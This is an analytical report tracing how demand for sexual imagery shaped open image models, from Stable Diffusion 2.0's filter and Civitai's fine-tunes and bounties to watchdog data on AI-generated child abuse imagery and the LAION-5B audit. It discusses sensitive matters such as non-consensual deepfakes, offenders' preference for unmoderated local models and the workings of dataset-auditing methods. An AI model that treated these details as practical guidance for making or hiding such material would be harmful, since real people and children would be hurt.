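Because of the filter, even users who had no interest in nudity had to work harder to get a good picture of a person. Stability AI released version 2.1 on 7 December, about two weeks after 2.0. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the new training set for 2.0 had improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but the adult-content filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset".

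A detector of this kind scores each picture for how likely it is to be sexual, and the developer discards those that score above a chosen cut-off. A stricter cut-off removes more pornography but also more harmless pictures that look a little like it, such as swimmers and portraits with bare shoulders. The harmless pictures removed can easily outnumber the pornographic ones. If 3 in every 100 pictures are pornographic and 20 are ordinary pictures of people, a filter that catches all the pornography but wrongly flags a quarter of the ordinary pictures will discard five harmless pictures for every three pornographic ones.

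For version 2.1, Stability AI made the filter less aggressive and trained 2.0 further on the enlarged data. It said that 2.1 still excluded adult content but was better at anatomy, hands and artistic styles, and that many old prompts worked again. In the model card, the company still warned that faces and people "may not be generated properly", and it said the filtering was only a partial remedy for the sexual content in LAION-5B.

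User pressure had therefore weakened a safeguard within two weeks. The company said it was responding to a complaint about pictures of people in general. It loosened the filter's cut-off but kept its policy of excluding sexual images.

### Whether users rejected the filter

The three versions differed in several ways that matter to the inference.

| | 1.x | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text encoder | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP |
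| Sexual images in the training data | Many | Removed with a strict filter | Removed with a looser filter |
| Ordinary pictures of people | Plentiful | Far fewer | Partly restored |
| Artists' names in prompts | Worked well | Mostly stopped working | Styles improved, according to Stability AI |
| Existing prompts and fine-tunes | Worked | Many prompts failed, and fine-tunes needed remaking | Many prompts worked again |

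Users may have stayed with version 1.x because they wanted nudity, competent pictures of clothed people, imitations of Greg Rutkowski's style or a favourite fine-tune. Reliance on a fine-tune would have kept people on the old model even if they had no complaint about the new one. When 2.0 appeared, Stability AI credited version 1 with "hundreds of other models and innovations", which people had built for the old weights and text encoder. The larger selection of add-ons and fine-tunes could also attract new users, as the larger selection of tapes did for VHS.

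It is also unclear how many people stayed. The company's announcements of 2.0 and 2.1 do not compare downloads or fine-tunes of the old and new versions. They report that version 1 collected 33,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in less than two months. Stars are bookmarks, so the count shows unusual interest in the first release among programmers, but not what they did when the second one arrived. Angry comments are not a reliable measure either, because people who are content with a new version have little reason to post about it.

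Version 2.1 comes closer to a fair test because it had the same encoder as 2.0 but a looser filter. Widespread adoption would suggest that users had mainly objected to the damage to ordinary pictures of people, but if few had switched, the reason could still have been the missing nudity, the remaining problems with artists' names or the fine-tunes available for the older model. Version 2.1 also had extra training, which complicates the comparison.

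Comparing users by what they wanted to make would be more informative. People who generated landscapes and buildings had little reason to mind the nudity filter, and according to Stability AI, 2.0 gave them better pictures. If they stayed with 1.x about as often as people who made sexual images, the more likely explanation would be the encoder and the existing fine-tunes. If they moved to 2.x and people who made sexual or nude images did not, the filter would be the more likely explanation.

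The events of late 2022 do support the weaker claim that some users objected specifically to the removal of sexual content, since they said so. The filter also made the model worse at generating ordinary pictures of people, which almost everyone wants, so people with no interest in pornography had a reason to oppose it too. A developer who could remove sexual images without making ordinary pictures of people worse would face fewer opponents.

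### Unstable Diffusion tries to raise money

Unstable Diffusion responded to Stable Diffusion 2.0 by trying to fund its own model. In December it began a crowdfunding campaign on Kickstarter, promising open models that would handle human anatomy better. The campaign raised $56,177 from 867 backers, according to CBR.

That was more than the group had first asked for, which suggests that some people cared enough about the restrictions to spend money on removing them. It is unclear how many of them wanted pornography. Kotaku's *Kickstarter Suspends AI-Generated Image (Well, Porn) Project [Update]* notes that the group worded its pitch very carefully to avoid stating its purpose, so some backers may have thought they were paying for a better art program.

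In its published rules, the group accepted the danger that Mostaque had described but made the opposite choice, planning "to exclude all children from our datasets" so that nobody could use its service for abuse. This could work for a model trained from scratch, but an existing version of Stable Diffusion would already have learned what children look like, and fine-tuning it on pictures without children would not reliably erase that.

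Kickstarter suspended the campaign on 21 December and refunded the backers. In its statement, the company asked whether projects of this kind copied artists' work without consent, exploited particular communities or put anyone at risk of harm. It did not mention pornography. Unstable Diffusion accused Kickstarter of giving in to "a loud subset of artists" and began asking supporters to contribute through its own website.

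## 2022 to early 2025: sexual fine-tunes, Civitai and paid requests

Unstable Diffusion wanted money to train its own model, but fine-tuning an existing one was much cheaper, and many hobbyists were soon doing it. From late 2022, many of them shared their work on Civitai, a hub for image models. Two families of fine-tunes for drawn pictures, Pony and Illustrious, became so popular that people began to use them as base models. Civitai also let users pay each other to make models and images, which left a public record of what some users were willing to pay for.

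### A hub that allowed sexual images

Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, started Civitai in 2022. *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, by the journalist Goldman, describes it as a "passion project" for people who shared Stable Diffusion models and pictures. It had 100,000 registered users by January 2023 and 3 million by November, according to Wikipedia's *Civitai*. CTPwiki's *CivitAI*, an entry in a wiki at Aarhus University, compares the site to an art platform where users display portfolios and contrasts it with the more technical Hugging Face.

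In November 2023 Civitai announced $5.1 million in funding from investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023) reports. 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* criticised the investment. The site was still losing money a year later. Civitai's report on 2024 lists one item of income as $3,900, or 0.19 percent of revenue, which implies total revenue of about $2 million. Barss argued that pornography buyers kept the early video industry alive, whereas investors at least partly kept Civitai going.

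Civitai allowed lawful sexual images and gave each picture a rating from PG to XXX. Researchers usually count R and above as NSFW. Those ratings cover graphic violence as well as nudity, so NSFW figures for the site somewhat overstate how much of its content was sexual.

Civitai's rules for real people were stricter. The site hosted models of identifiable people but prohibited users from publicly sharing explicit images of them. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) points out that Civitai had no control over what people did with a model after downloading it. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) explains that models are hard for hubs to moderate because they are tools as well as content. A moderator can tell whether a picture breaks the rules by looking at it, but the same model of an actress can make either a portrait or a fake nude.

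Maier knew that people were using the site for sexual images and chose not to stop them. In an interview quoted in DIYPhotography's *AI-generator Civitai under fire for creating NSFW images of children*, he said a ban would have put the company "at risk of hampering the development of the community too early". He added that people making NSFW images were improving the models "in ways that kind of transcend that use case". Maier had an interest in defending his decision, but his comments are direct evidence that a major hub kept its rules permissive partly because it valued these users.

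OctoML, which provided the computing for Civitai's image generator, added its own NSFW filter after 404 Media investigated Civitai. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* quoted a Civitai manager who called the filter "very conservative". OctoML later ended its contract with Civitai.

### How two fine-tunes became base models

Pony and Illustrious derive from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger base model that Stability AI released in 2023. One of SDXL's two text encoders is the OpenAI encoder that Stability AI had dropped from version 2.0.

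Pony began as a project to draw characters from the cartoon *My Little Pony*. For the sixth version, V6, its creator, who goes by AstraliteHeart, started with about 10 million images and cut them to 2.6 million. AstraliteHeart's *Towards Pony Diffusion V7* says that more than half of the training images were safe for work, so nearly half may not have been. That mixture was very different from the filtered data used to train Stable Diffusion 2.0.

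AstraliteHeart (2024) spent weeks rating pictures by hand, then trained a small model to predict those ratings from a picture's CLIP embedding. This model could rate millions of pictures that nobody had time to look at. AstraliteHeart used its ratings to select training images and to add quality labels to their captions. Users could then ask for pictures of the highest quality.

The company Onoma AI released Illustrious in September 2024. It trained the model mainly on Danbooru, an image board with more than 8 million drawings in the style of Japanese animation, or anime (Park, Koh and colleagues, 2024, *Illustrious*). Volunteers there give each picture detailed tags for its characters, clothing, pose and artist. The first version of Illustrious used 7.5 million images and a later one 20 million. The developers removed as few pictures as they could, mostly very small or oddly shaped ones.

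Park and colleagues kept sexual pictures in the training data and tried to control them through the captions. Training software ordinarily leaves out some tags at random so that the model does not depend too heavily on any of them. But if it leaves out the tag for nudity, the model is trained on a nude whose caption doesn't mention nudity, and may learn to draw nudes that nobody asked for. Park and colleagues therefore never dropped such tags. They report that this made it possible to prevent unwanted sexual images, though accurate tags also help people who do want them. Labelling the images avoided the damage that removing them had done to Stable Diffusion 2.0, but it left the decision to generate sexual images entirely to the user.

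Both families attracted large numbers of add-ons. By January 2025, 94 percent of everything published on Civitai were LoRAs and other add-ons, according to Wagner and Cetinic. Someone with time to make only one LoRA of a favourite character will usually make it for the family with the most users, which reinforces that family's lead, as the supply of tapes did for VHS.

Limitations in a base model can also lead users to make add-ons. AstraliteHeart left artists' names out of Pony's captions so that users could not easily copy a living artist's style, and users responded by making style LoRAs. One collection of styles for Pony became Civitai's second most downloaded add-on, with 520,245 downloads.

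### Sexual content or better drawing

Neither developer presents sexual images as the main purpose. AstraliteHeart says that some uses of V6 "diverge from my initial vision" and attributes much of its quality to captions in ordinary sentences, which about half the training images had. Park and colleagues emphasise resolution, anatomy and accurate characters. These technical explanations are plausible, though developers looking for partners may prefer not to talk about pornography.

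Illustrious also had far more training than its rivals. Its first version trained for 781,250 steps of 192 pictures each, or 150 million picture viewings. A competing anime fine-tune of SDXL had 8.7 million, about a seventeenth as many. Most datasets for anime models come from Danbooru, so rivals probably had access to many of the same sexual drawings, and sexual content alone probably doesn't explain Illustrious's advantage over them.

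Users cared about competent drawing. The most downloaded add-on on Civitai, with 594,253 downloads, helps people avoid badly drawn pictures. *Civiverse* (De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic, 2024) examined the prompts behind images posted on the site and found that the most common phrases were requests for high quality, while "bad anatomy" was what users most often asked the model to avoid. People who want sexual images presumably care about anatomy too, so these preferences do not show what the pictures were for.

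There is better evidence that Illustrious and Pony were especially useful for sexual images. In the eight-hub survey, Wang and colleagues found that 57 percent of the restricted-use models that disclosed a base model were built on one of the two. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most common base among Civitai LoRAs in general. The comparison is rough, because the eight-hub survey ran until May 2026 and Illustrious had another year to grow.

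Illustrious had also overtaken Pony in that survey, with 7,917 models to 4,779, although Pony had a head start and a large collection of add-ons. Both families were trained on sexual images, so permissiveness alone cannot explain the change. Better drawing, more detailed tags or the return of artists' names could explain it, or Illustrious may have been better at producing sexual images.

Sexual training data may also have improved the drawing, because pictures of unclothed bodies in varied poses show anatomy that helps a model draw clothed figures. A fair test would train the same base model twice, with the same number of images captioned in the same way, but replace the sexual images with non-sexual ones the second time. Without such a test, the most reasonable conclusion is that sexual content helped these model families succeed but would not have been enough without good drawing and tagging.

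The continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is similarly ambiguous. The model predates Stability AI's data filter, and at least 22 of the 30 most downloaded add-ons in January 2025 were for that version. This fits the prediction that an unfiltered model would keep its users. But 1.5 also runs on cheaper hardware than SDXL, and its add-ons have had longer to accumulate downloads.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined fine-tunes shared in an online community that makes fake nudes of real people. Most were based on ordinary SDXL (35.9 percent) or Flux, a newer general model (29.5 percent), rather than on either anime family. People who want erotic drawings and people who want realistic fakes appear to favour different models.

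### How much of the site was sexual

Estimates of how much of Civitai was sexual depend heavily on what researchers counted. For *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (2024), Wei, Zhu and colleagues collected the records of all the models and images they could find up to 15 December 2023, a total of 87,042 models and 2,740,149 images. They had ChatGPT sort the most common tags into themes and corrected its mistakes by hand. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues collected 6.5 million images posted between October 2023 and April 2024. Wagner and Cetinic covered more than 40 million images from January 2023 to December 2024.

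| Study | What it counted as NSFW | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wei and colleagues | Images with any tag from the NSFW theme | 72% |
| Wei and colleagues | Prompts flagged by OpenAI's moderation program | 27% |
| Wei and colleagues | Models with any tag from the NSFW theme | 17% |
| Wei and colleagues | Models that Civitai labelled NSFW | 9% |
| De Rosa Palmini and colleagues | Images with a rating above PG-13 | 55%, rising to 73% |
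| Wagner and Cetinic | Images in Civitai's NSFW levels | 41%, rising to 80% |

The 72 percent figure is probably too high as an estimate of the share of sexual images in late 2023, because the theme included tags such as "sexy attire". De Rosa Palmini and colleagues found 55 to 58 percent in the last three months of that year. The 27 percent figure for prompts is probably too low, because a model that tends to draw nudes may do so without an explicit request.

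Far fewer models than images were NSFW, whichever measure is used. Among people who had published at least three models, more than 58 percent had never made a sexual model or one of a real person. Wei and colleagues found that 88 percent of the images Civitai labelled NSFW came from models without that label. Most people making sexual images therefore did not need a specialised sexual model, and removing every model labelled NSFW from a hub would not have affected most of this activity.

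The label may miss models that are sexual in practice. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most popular standalone models the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. This difference was greater than in Stability AI's own models. The test was small, with only ten models and one starting noise, but it suggests that some general-purpose fine-tunes had learned to sexualise women by default.

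NSFW images made up a growing share of the images on Civitai. Monthly figures from De Rosa Palmini and colleagues show that the number of NSFW images grew sixfold between October 2023 and April 2024, while the number of other images grew less than threefold. This trend runs against Coopersmith's pattern from earlier media, which predicts that pornography's share will shrink as a technology spreads.

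A rising NSFW share on Civitai does not show that AI images in general were becoming more sexual. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues caution that services such as DALL-E and Adobe Firefly restricted sexual images, which may have pushed people who wanted them towards open models. If everyone else increasingly used the restricted services, the NSFW share could rise on Civitai while falling across all services. Wei and colleagues' comparison of prompts fits this explanation. OpenAI's moderation program gave Civitai prompts an average NSFW score of 0.286 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.007 for the hosted service Midjourney and 0.005 for Stable Diffusion's chat server.

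The images people posted were also a small part of what they made. Civitai reported that users generated 599.6 million images and videos on the site in 2024, about fifteen times as many as in Wagner and Cetinic's whole two-year collection. People may have kept their most explicit images private, or posted them more often because they attracted attention. A few busy users could also have had a large effect. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) reports that the 6.5 million images came from 52,905 people, an average of 124 each, and that more than half of the prompts were exact repeats.

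The 80 percent for December 2024 may not be directly comparable with the 73 percent for April. In a separate analysis of the people shown, Wagner and Cetinic counted everything above PG, the mildest rating, as NSFW, which would include revealing clothes. Their monthly figures may have used the same rule. NSFW classifiers also wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men, and women outnumbered men in the site's images by about six to one. These problems probably do not account for all of the rise, because it is so large, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

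### What the site rewarded

Civitai worked much like a social network. Users could search by tag, follow creators, rate models and vote for which models to add to the site's image generator. They could tip creators in Buzz, an internal currency that cost a dollar per 1,000 units. The site ranked creators on leaderboards, including one for people who made models of celebrities.

Sexual models did well under this system. Wei and colleagues found that models with Civitai's NSFW label averaged 3,843 downloads, compared with 1,156 for other models. They also received about three times as many favourites and twice as much Buzz. Creators who shared sexual images tended to have more followers and more influential ones.

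Models of real people averaged 582 downloads each, fewer than models overall. They made up 15.5 percent of models but accounted for only 5.5 percent of posted images. Each appeals mainly to people interested in one person, and users who made explicit images with them had good reason not to post the results. Even so, the Oxford study *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted nearly 35,000 such models with close to 15 million downloads in total, as cited in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026).

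Wagner and Cetinic suspect that creators add popular tags such as "woman" and "sexy" so that more people find their models, which makes those tags still more common. This is plausible, but Civitai did not disclose how tags affected a model's visibility, and the download figures do not prove it. Sexual models may have been popular simply because many visitors wanted them, and full models may get more downloads than LoRAs whatever their subject.

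Anime communities also influenced how people made new models. Writing captions for training pictures is tedious, so most creators use a program that tags them automatically. Wagner and Cetinic were able to identify the program used for about 11,000 of the most downloaded models. More than 70 percent of these models used vocabulary from Danbooru, which has many explicit sexual tags and relatively few for subjects such as nature. The vocabulary appeared even in 42.6 percent of the models of real people. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from Danbooru's "sex" category, and 5.6 percent had tags that usually refer to sexualised drawings of minors.

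This is a stronger influence than early adoption. People making models of all kinds relied on tools built around the tags of Danbooru, an image board with a lot of sexual material. However, the tools were popular at least partly because they were free, convenient and good at describing characters. Danbooru's users also had not created the tags for training AI.

### Paid requests

In October 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users offer Buzz for a model or image they wanted. Other users submitted entries, and the requester could reward one or more. A bounty is a clearer sign of demand than a download because the requester has to describe what they want and offer something for it.

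Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. About 84 percent had ended in an award. Most of the bounties (2,984) were for a LoRA, a tool that requesters and others could use repeatedly, and another 1,475 were for an image.

The researchers first classified a bounty as NSFW if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or above, which covered 43 percent of bounties. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, check the rest for requests that were sexual in wording or purpose, which raised the share to 48 percent. Fictional characters were the next largest category, at 30 percent.

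A bounty counted as NSFW if even one of its example pictures was rated R, including for violence rather than sex. OpenAI's moderation program gave the same result as the classification based on Civitai's ratings for 77 percent of bounties, and for 84 percent when the researchers treated R as safe. The true share of sexual requests could therefore be somewhat below 48 percent.

The weekly share of NSFW bounties rose steadily and passed half by September 2024. Civitai's ban in August on bounties for depictions of real people may have helped raise the share past half, because Ghosh and colleagues had classified most of those bounties as safe for work. Removing all the real-person bounties from the full set would raise the NSFW share from 48 to about 51 percent. But the rise began long before the ban, so the ban cannot explain the whole trend.

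Ghosh and colleagues found 323 requests for real people, nearly 7 percent of the total. Of these, 289 were for women and 31 for men, and actors were the largest group. Only 24 of the 323 were NSFW. More may have had a sexual purpose, since someone who asks for a non-sexual model of an actress can later use it to make fake nudes. In four cases the requester claimed to be the person or the person's spouse, but nobody could verify this.

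The researchers used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated requests were among users. It is G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ), where xᵢ is the number of bounties that user i posted and n is the number of users. G is 0 if every user posts the same number of bounties and approaches 1 if one user posts them all. If four people post one bounty each and a fifth posts six, G is 0.4.

| Type of bounty | Gini coefficient | Share posted by the top 20% of requesters |
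| --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 0.45 | 56% |
| Safe for work | 0.41 | 53% |
| NSFW | 0.37 | 49% |

NSFW requests were spread most evenly across users, so a small group of enthusiasts does not account for their large share. Requests for real people were the most concentrated among a few users, though the differences between categories were modest. Moderators could have reviewed a good part of the requests for real people by watching the most active requesters, but nearly half came from other users.

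Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties for real people, saying that it allowed only safe-for-work images and explaining how the person depicted could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6 percent of the safe-for-work requests but only 58.3 percent (14 of 24) of the NSFW ones, where it mattered most. With so few NSFW requests, the size of the gap is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues also found that bounties for real people remained on the site after the August ban.

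### Money as a motive

NSFW bounties paid an average of $6.00 and a total of about $13,800, while other bounties paid an average of $5.30 and a total of about $13,500. Ghosh and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds because some requesters discussed paying additional people outside the system.

NSFW requests made up 48 percent of Civitai's bounties and about 51 percent of the money paid, so people who wanted sexual images did not provide the disproportionate share that the telephone business would lead one to expect. NSFW bounties paid an average of 70 cents more, a small difference given that payments within each group varied by about $10. Bounties were a tiny part of Civitai's business, though, and the people who spent the most on generating images may have differed from those who posted bounties.

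A few dollars is also very little pay for making a LoRA, which involves collecting pictures, training and testing. The average NSFW model in Wei and colleagues' data had received only 70 Buzz in tips, or seven cents. Money from the site cannot have been the main motive for most creators. They may have wanted the model themselves, enjoyed the work or liked having followers.

Some creators earned money outside Civitai. Their profiles could link to paid accounts on sites such as Patreon, and Wang and colleagues found one campaign of 668 restricted-use models whose commission service had completed 914 orders. These creators could use free models to advertise their paid work. Cutting off payments would hurt them more than hobbyists, who were already making sexual models for almost nothing.

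## 2023 to 2026: what watchdogs found about child abuse imagery

There is no public record of demand for child sexual abuse material comparable to Civitai's bounties. Researchers depend on the few organisations that may lawfully search for the material or that receive reports of it, and each sees only part of what people make. Their records since 2023 are a fair guide to which tools offenders prefer but a much poorer guide to how many images exist.

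The Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a non-profit child-safety organisation, published an early warning, *Generative ML and CSAM*, in June 2023. Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) reported that people working on open models had made adult images increasingly realistic, and that people were already using the same models and techniques to make AI CSAM. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to become common very soon.

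If they are right, people who wanted lawful pornography helped to improve tools that abusers then used. It is harder to say how much that help mattered, because abusers would also have benefited from work on hands, faces and lighting by people with no interest in sexual images.

In December 2023 Rebecca Portnoff, Thorn's director of data science, told Fortune (2023) that the prevalence of AI-generated images among abusers was small but growing steadily. A later review by Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, calls open diffusion models a "significant step-change" because they made this misuse possible for people without technical skills. Portnoff contributed to both sources, so the review is not an independent check on the earlier one.

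### One forum in September 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed. It acts on reports from the public and does its own searches. By October 2023 the public had sent it only about 100 reports involving AI-generated content of any kind, and 15 of them led to illegal AI images of children. In 2022 the IWF had found abuse images on more than 255,000 web pages.

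The IWF's analysts found far more when they searched for it themselves. For *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), they identified 20,254 AI-generated images posted during September on one forum on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. They excluded 9,146 images that showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts then assessed the remaining 11,108 in a combined 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds per image.

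They judged 2,978 images to be criminal under British law. Of these, 2,562 were realistic enough to count as "pseudo-photographs", and 416 were drawings or similar images that a separate law prohibits. The criminal images made up 27 percent of those assessed and 15 percent of all the AI images on the forum that month. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite the study for "over 20,000 suspected" images, a number that includes the pictures the analysts set aside.

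More than half of the assessed images that fell short of the criminal standard showed children without sexual activity. The IWF thought the police would class most of these as borderline, for example because the children were partly undressed.

British law sorts criminal photographs and pseudo-photographs into three categories by severity. Category A, the most severe, covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with animals. It accounted for 22 percent of the forum's criminal pseudo-photographs, close to the 20 percent the IWF recorded across the internet in 2022. The AI images therefore did not seem more extreme than other abuse material at that point. But the forum may not have been typical, because its users favoured milder images and images of girls, and a few regular creators had posted large batches.

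The forum study also found that several long-standing forums had added sections for AI images, which were growing in popularity, though most of the material on such forums was still real. Some users insulted people who posted AI images, and the IWF thought that perhaps the vast majority of these communities had no interest in them. Some users objected to the quality of the images, which was about to improve. Others wanted images of real abuse, so a better model would not satisfy them.

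### The audit of LAION-5B

People had suspected for years that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the early versions of Stable Diffusion, contained child abuse images. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that LAION's leaders discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021. Nobody had measured how many there were, partly because the law forbids most people from searching for such images.

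David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found a way to check without looking at the pictures. LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion web links with captions and other data, and does not contain the images themselves. Thiel could therefore send links to outside services and record the results. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined four methods:

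- Microsoft's PhotoDNA service fetched images that LAION's own detector had rated as probably NSFW, and compared them with known abuse images using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture.
- A similarity search used confirmed matches to pick out other entries in the dataset, which then went through PhotoDNA too.
- A classifier made by Thorn looked for abuse images that were not yet on any list.
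- A database from NCMEC supplied exact hashes, which match only if two files are identical. The team compared these with hashes already stored in the dataset, without fetching anything.

Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who may lawfully view such material, then examined suspected images and discarded false matches. Their decisions also improved the similarity search. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that a wrongly flagged photograph of a toaster would have led the search to more toasters.

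The audit identified 3,226 suspected images, or one for every 1.8 million links, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. About 30 percent of the links that Thiel checked no longer worked, and abuse images are especially likely to disappear from the web. The developers who trained models on the dataset in 2022 therefore probably downloaded more of these images than the audit could find. Thiel guessed that they had downloaded two to five times as many.

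It is unclear how much these images affected the models. Thiel thought they probably had some influence but did not attribute the ability to produce AI CSAM mainly to them, because a model can combine things it learned separately. Repeated copies of the same image were a particular concern because a model could learn a specific victim's likeness from them.

Most of the abuse images the audit found were among the pictures that LAION's detector had rated as very likely NSFW. The training data for the first Stable Diffusion models included that part of the collection. Stable Diffusion 2.0's unpopular filter also relied on a LAION detector, so it probably removed most of the abuse images along with the lawful pornography, although it wasn't designed to find them.

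### Withdrawal and re-release

LAION took the dataset offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the audit. It had heard about the findings from a journalist and later complained that Stanford should have warned it weeks earlier so it could act before the news came out.

Thiel began the project hoping to remove the links to abuse images from LAION's files, but had to give up on the idea. The files kept a public history of changes, so deleting a few thousand entries would have left a list of exactly where to find the images.

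In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion links. It removed tens of millions of other links at the same time, so that anyone comparing the old and new versions cannot tell which of the missing links led to abuse images. According to LAION (2024), one edition leaves out about 65 million entries from the original, and a stricter edition leaves out 176 million, including most of the NSFW pictures.

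LAION found the illegal links by comparing the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from the IWF and the Canadian centre, along with others from Thiel. It found 2,236 matches, including the 1,008 that the audit had confirmed. LAION called this total a "strict upper bound" and said it refuted claims of many thousands.

That conclusion is too strong, because the lists contain only images already found and catalogued, and exact hashes miss cropped or resized copies. LAION is right that many of the 2,236 links were probably dead by 2024, which means few people could still have reached abuse images through them. But a model trained in 2022 may have learned from images that have since disappeared. The two sides disagree about the size of a very small fraction, since even five times Thiel's count of suspected images would be only one link in about 360,000.

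Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models that people had already trained on the old version. Thiel considered those models the source of most of the harm. The audit recommended retiring models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had no added safety measures, and ending their distribution where feasible. Runway, a company that had worked with Stability AI, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face about eight months later, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect the thousands of models that other people had already built on it.

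### More videos and fewer still images in 2025

For 2025, IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 for 2024 and 2025, which leaves 7,007 for 2024. The total therefore rose by about 15 percent, but its makeup changed much more.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
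| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports containing realistic AI CSAM | 193 | 491 |
| Images and videos in total | 7,007 | 8,029 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 |
| Still images (total minus videos) | 6,994 | 4,586 |
| Images and videos per report | 36 | 16 |

The number of still images fell by about a third while the number of videos rose from almost none to thousands. The IWF's analysts believe some people switched from making pictures to making videos, and the IWF suggests that the open video models released that year contributed to the increase. The IWF also reports the increase as more than 26,000 percent, a figure that is so large mostly because it had found so few videos in 2024.

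The number of reports grew much faster than the number of images and videos because reports contained fewer of them on average. People who make AI images often share them in large batches, so a few large collections can raise or lower the annual total even if the number of people making the images barely changes.

The IWF announced in October 2026 that it had found more AI images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the totals as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025, excluding videos. The 2025 total is slightly lower than the annual figures imply, perhaps because the IWF counted differently. An increase of 40 percent in half the time is large, but 2025 was a low year for still images, and 6,310 is still below the total for 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total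 will be about 80 percent higher than in 2024.

### Whether AI videos are more extreme

Sixty-five percent of the AI videos that the IWF found in 2025 were in Category A, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. The IWF concludes that offenders are using AI to create more violent material. In 2023, it had found that the AI images on the forum were about as severe as abuse images in general.

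Such a difference is unsurprising, because someone filming abuse needs access to a child and risks being caught, whereas someone generating a video needs neither a child nor an accomplice. The tools had also improved. Analysts said most AI images from 2023 showed one child standing still, while those from 2025 could show several people interacting.

But part of the 22-point gap could come from where the analysts found the videos. The IWF's ordinary caseload includes a lot of "self-generated" material, which children record themselves, often because someone has tricked or pressured them. AI videos come from a different mix of sources, including forums where users compete to impress each other. Comparing AI videos with other videos from the same forums would be more convincing.

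### What the IWF's totals measure

The IWF acknowledges that its totals depend on what the public reports and where its analysts look. In 2023 it noted that searching for AI images would turn up more of them but leave less time for sites known to contain real abuse. A rise in the count may therefore mean that there is more AI material, that analysts are searching for it more, or both.

Analysts also record an image as AI-generated only when its source or the data stored in the file indicates this. In 2023 they could often recognise AI images by their mistakes, such as extra fingers. The IWF now says that some are recognisable only because an analyst knows the victim and knows that the event never happened. As the models improve, more AI images will probably be counted as ordinary photographs, so the official AI total could level off while the real number keeps rising.

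AI material remains a small part of what the IWF handles. The IWF acted on more than 300,000 reports containing abuse material in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*, so the 491 reports with realistic AI material were fewer than one in 600. The true share is probably higher, because analysts cannot identify some AI images and the IWF has no access to encrypted chats or private computers.

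Reports from victims avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on where analysts search. The IWF helps to run Report Remove, which lets children in the UK ask for sexual images of themselves to be taken down. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), reports that 420 requests from children in 2026 concerned pictures they believed had been faked or altered, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. The number is modest, but it covers only children who knew about the images and the service and were willing to use it.

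Surveys produce much larger numbers. A study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT, which the IWF cites, found that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. Many of these images may never have appeared where the IWF could find them. The survey is better evidence of how many children are affected, but it depends on what children know and are willing to tell an interviewer. It also does not identify the tools used to make the images.

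### Open models and fine-tunes

The IWF says open models are the "tool of choice" for people who make AI CSAM because the models run locally and without moderation. Analysts saw forum members warn each other against company-run services for fear of being traced, and some forums banned people who tried to use such services. The IWF estimates that open models are several months behind the best commercial ones, so offenders are evidently willing to accept somewhat worse images in return for privacy.

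People who want lawful adult images choose open models mainly because hosted services refuse their requests. If a hosted service began to allow such images, many of them might go back to it, but people who make AI CSAM would still have a reason to stay away.

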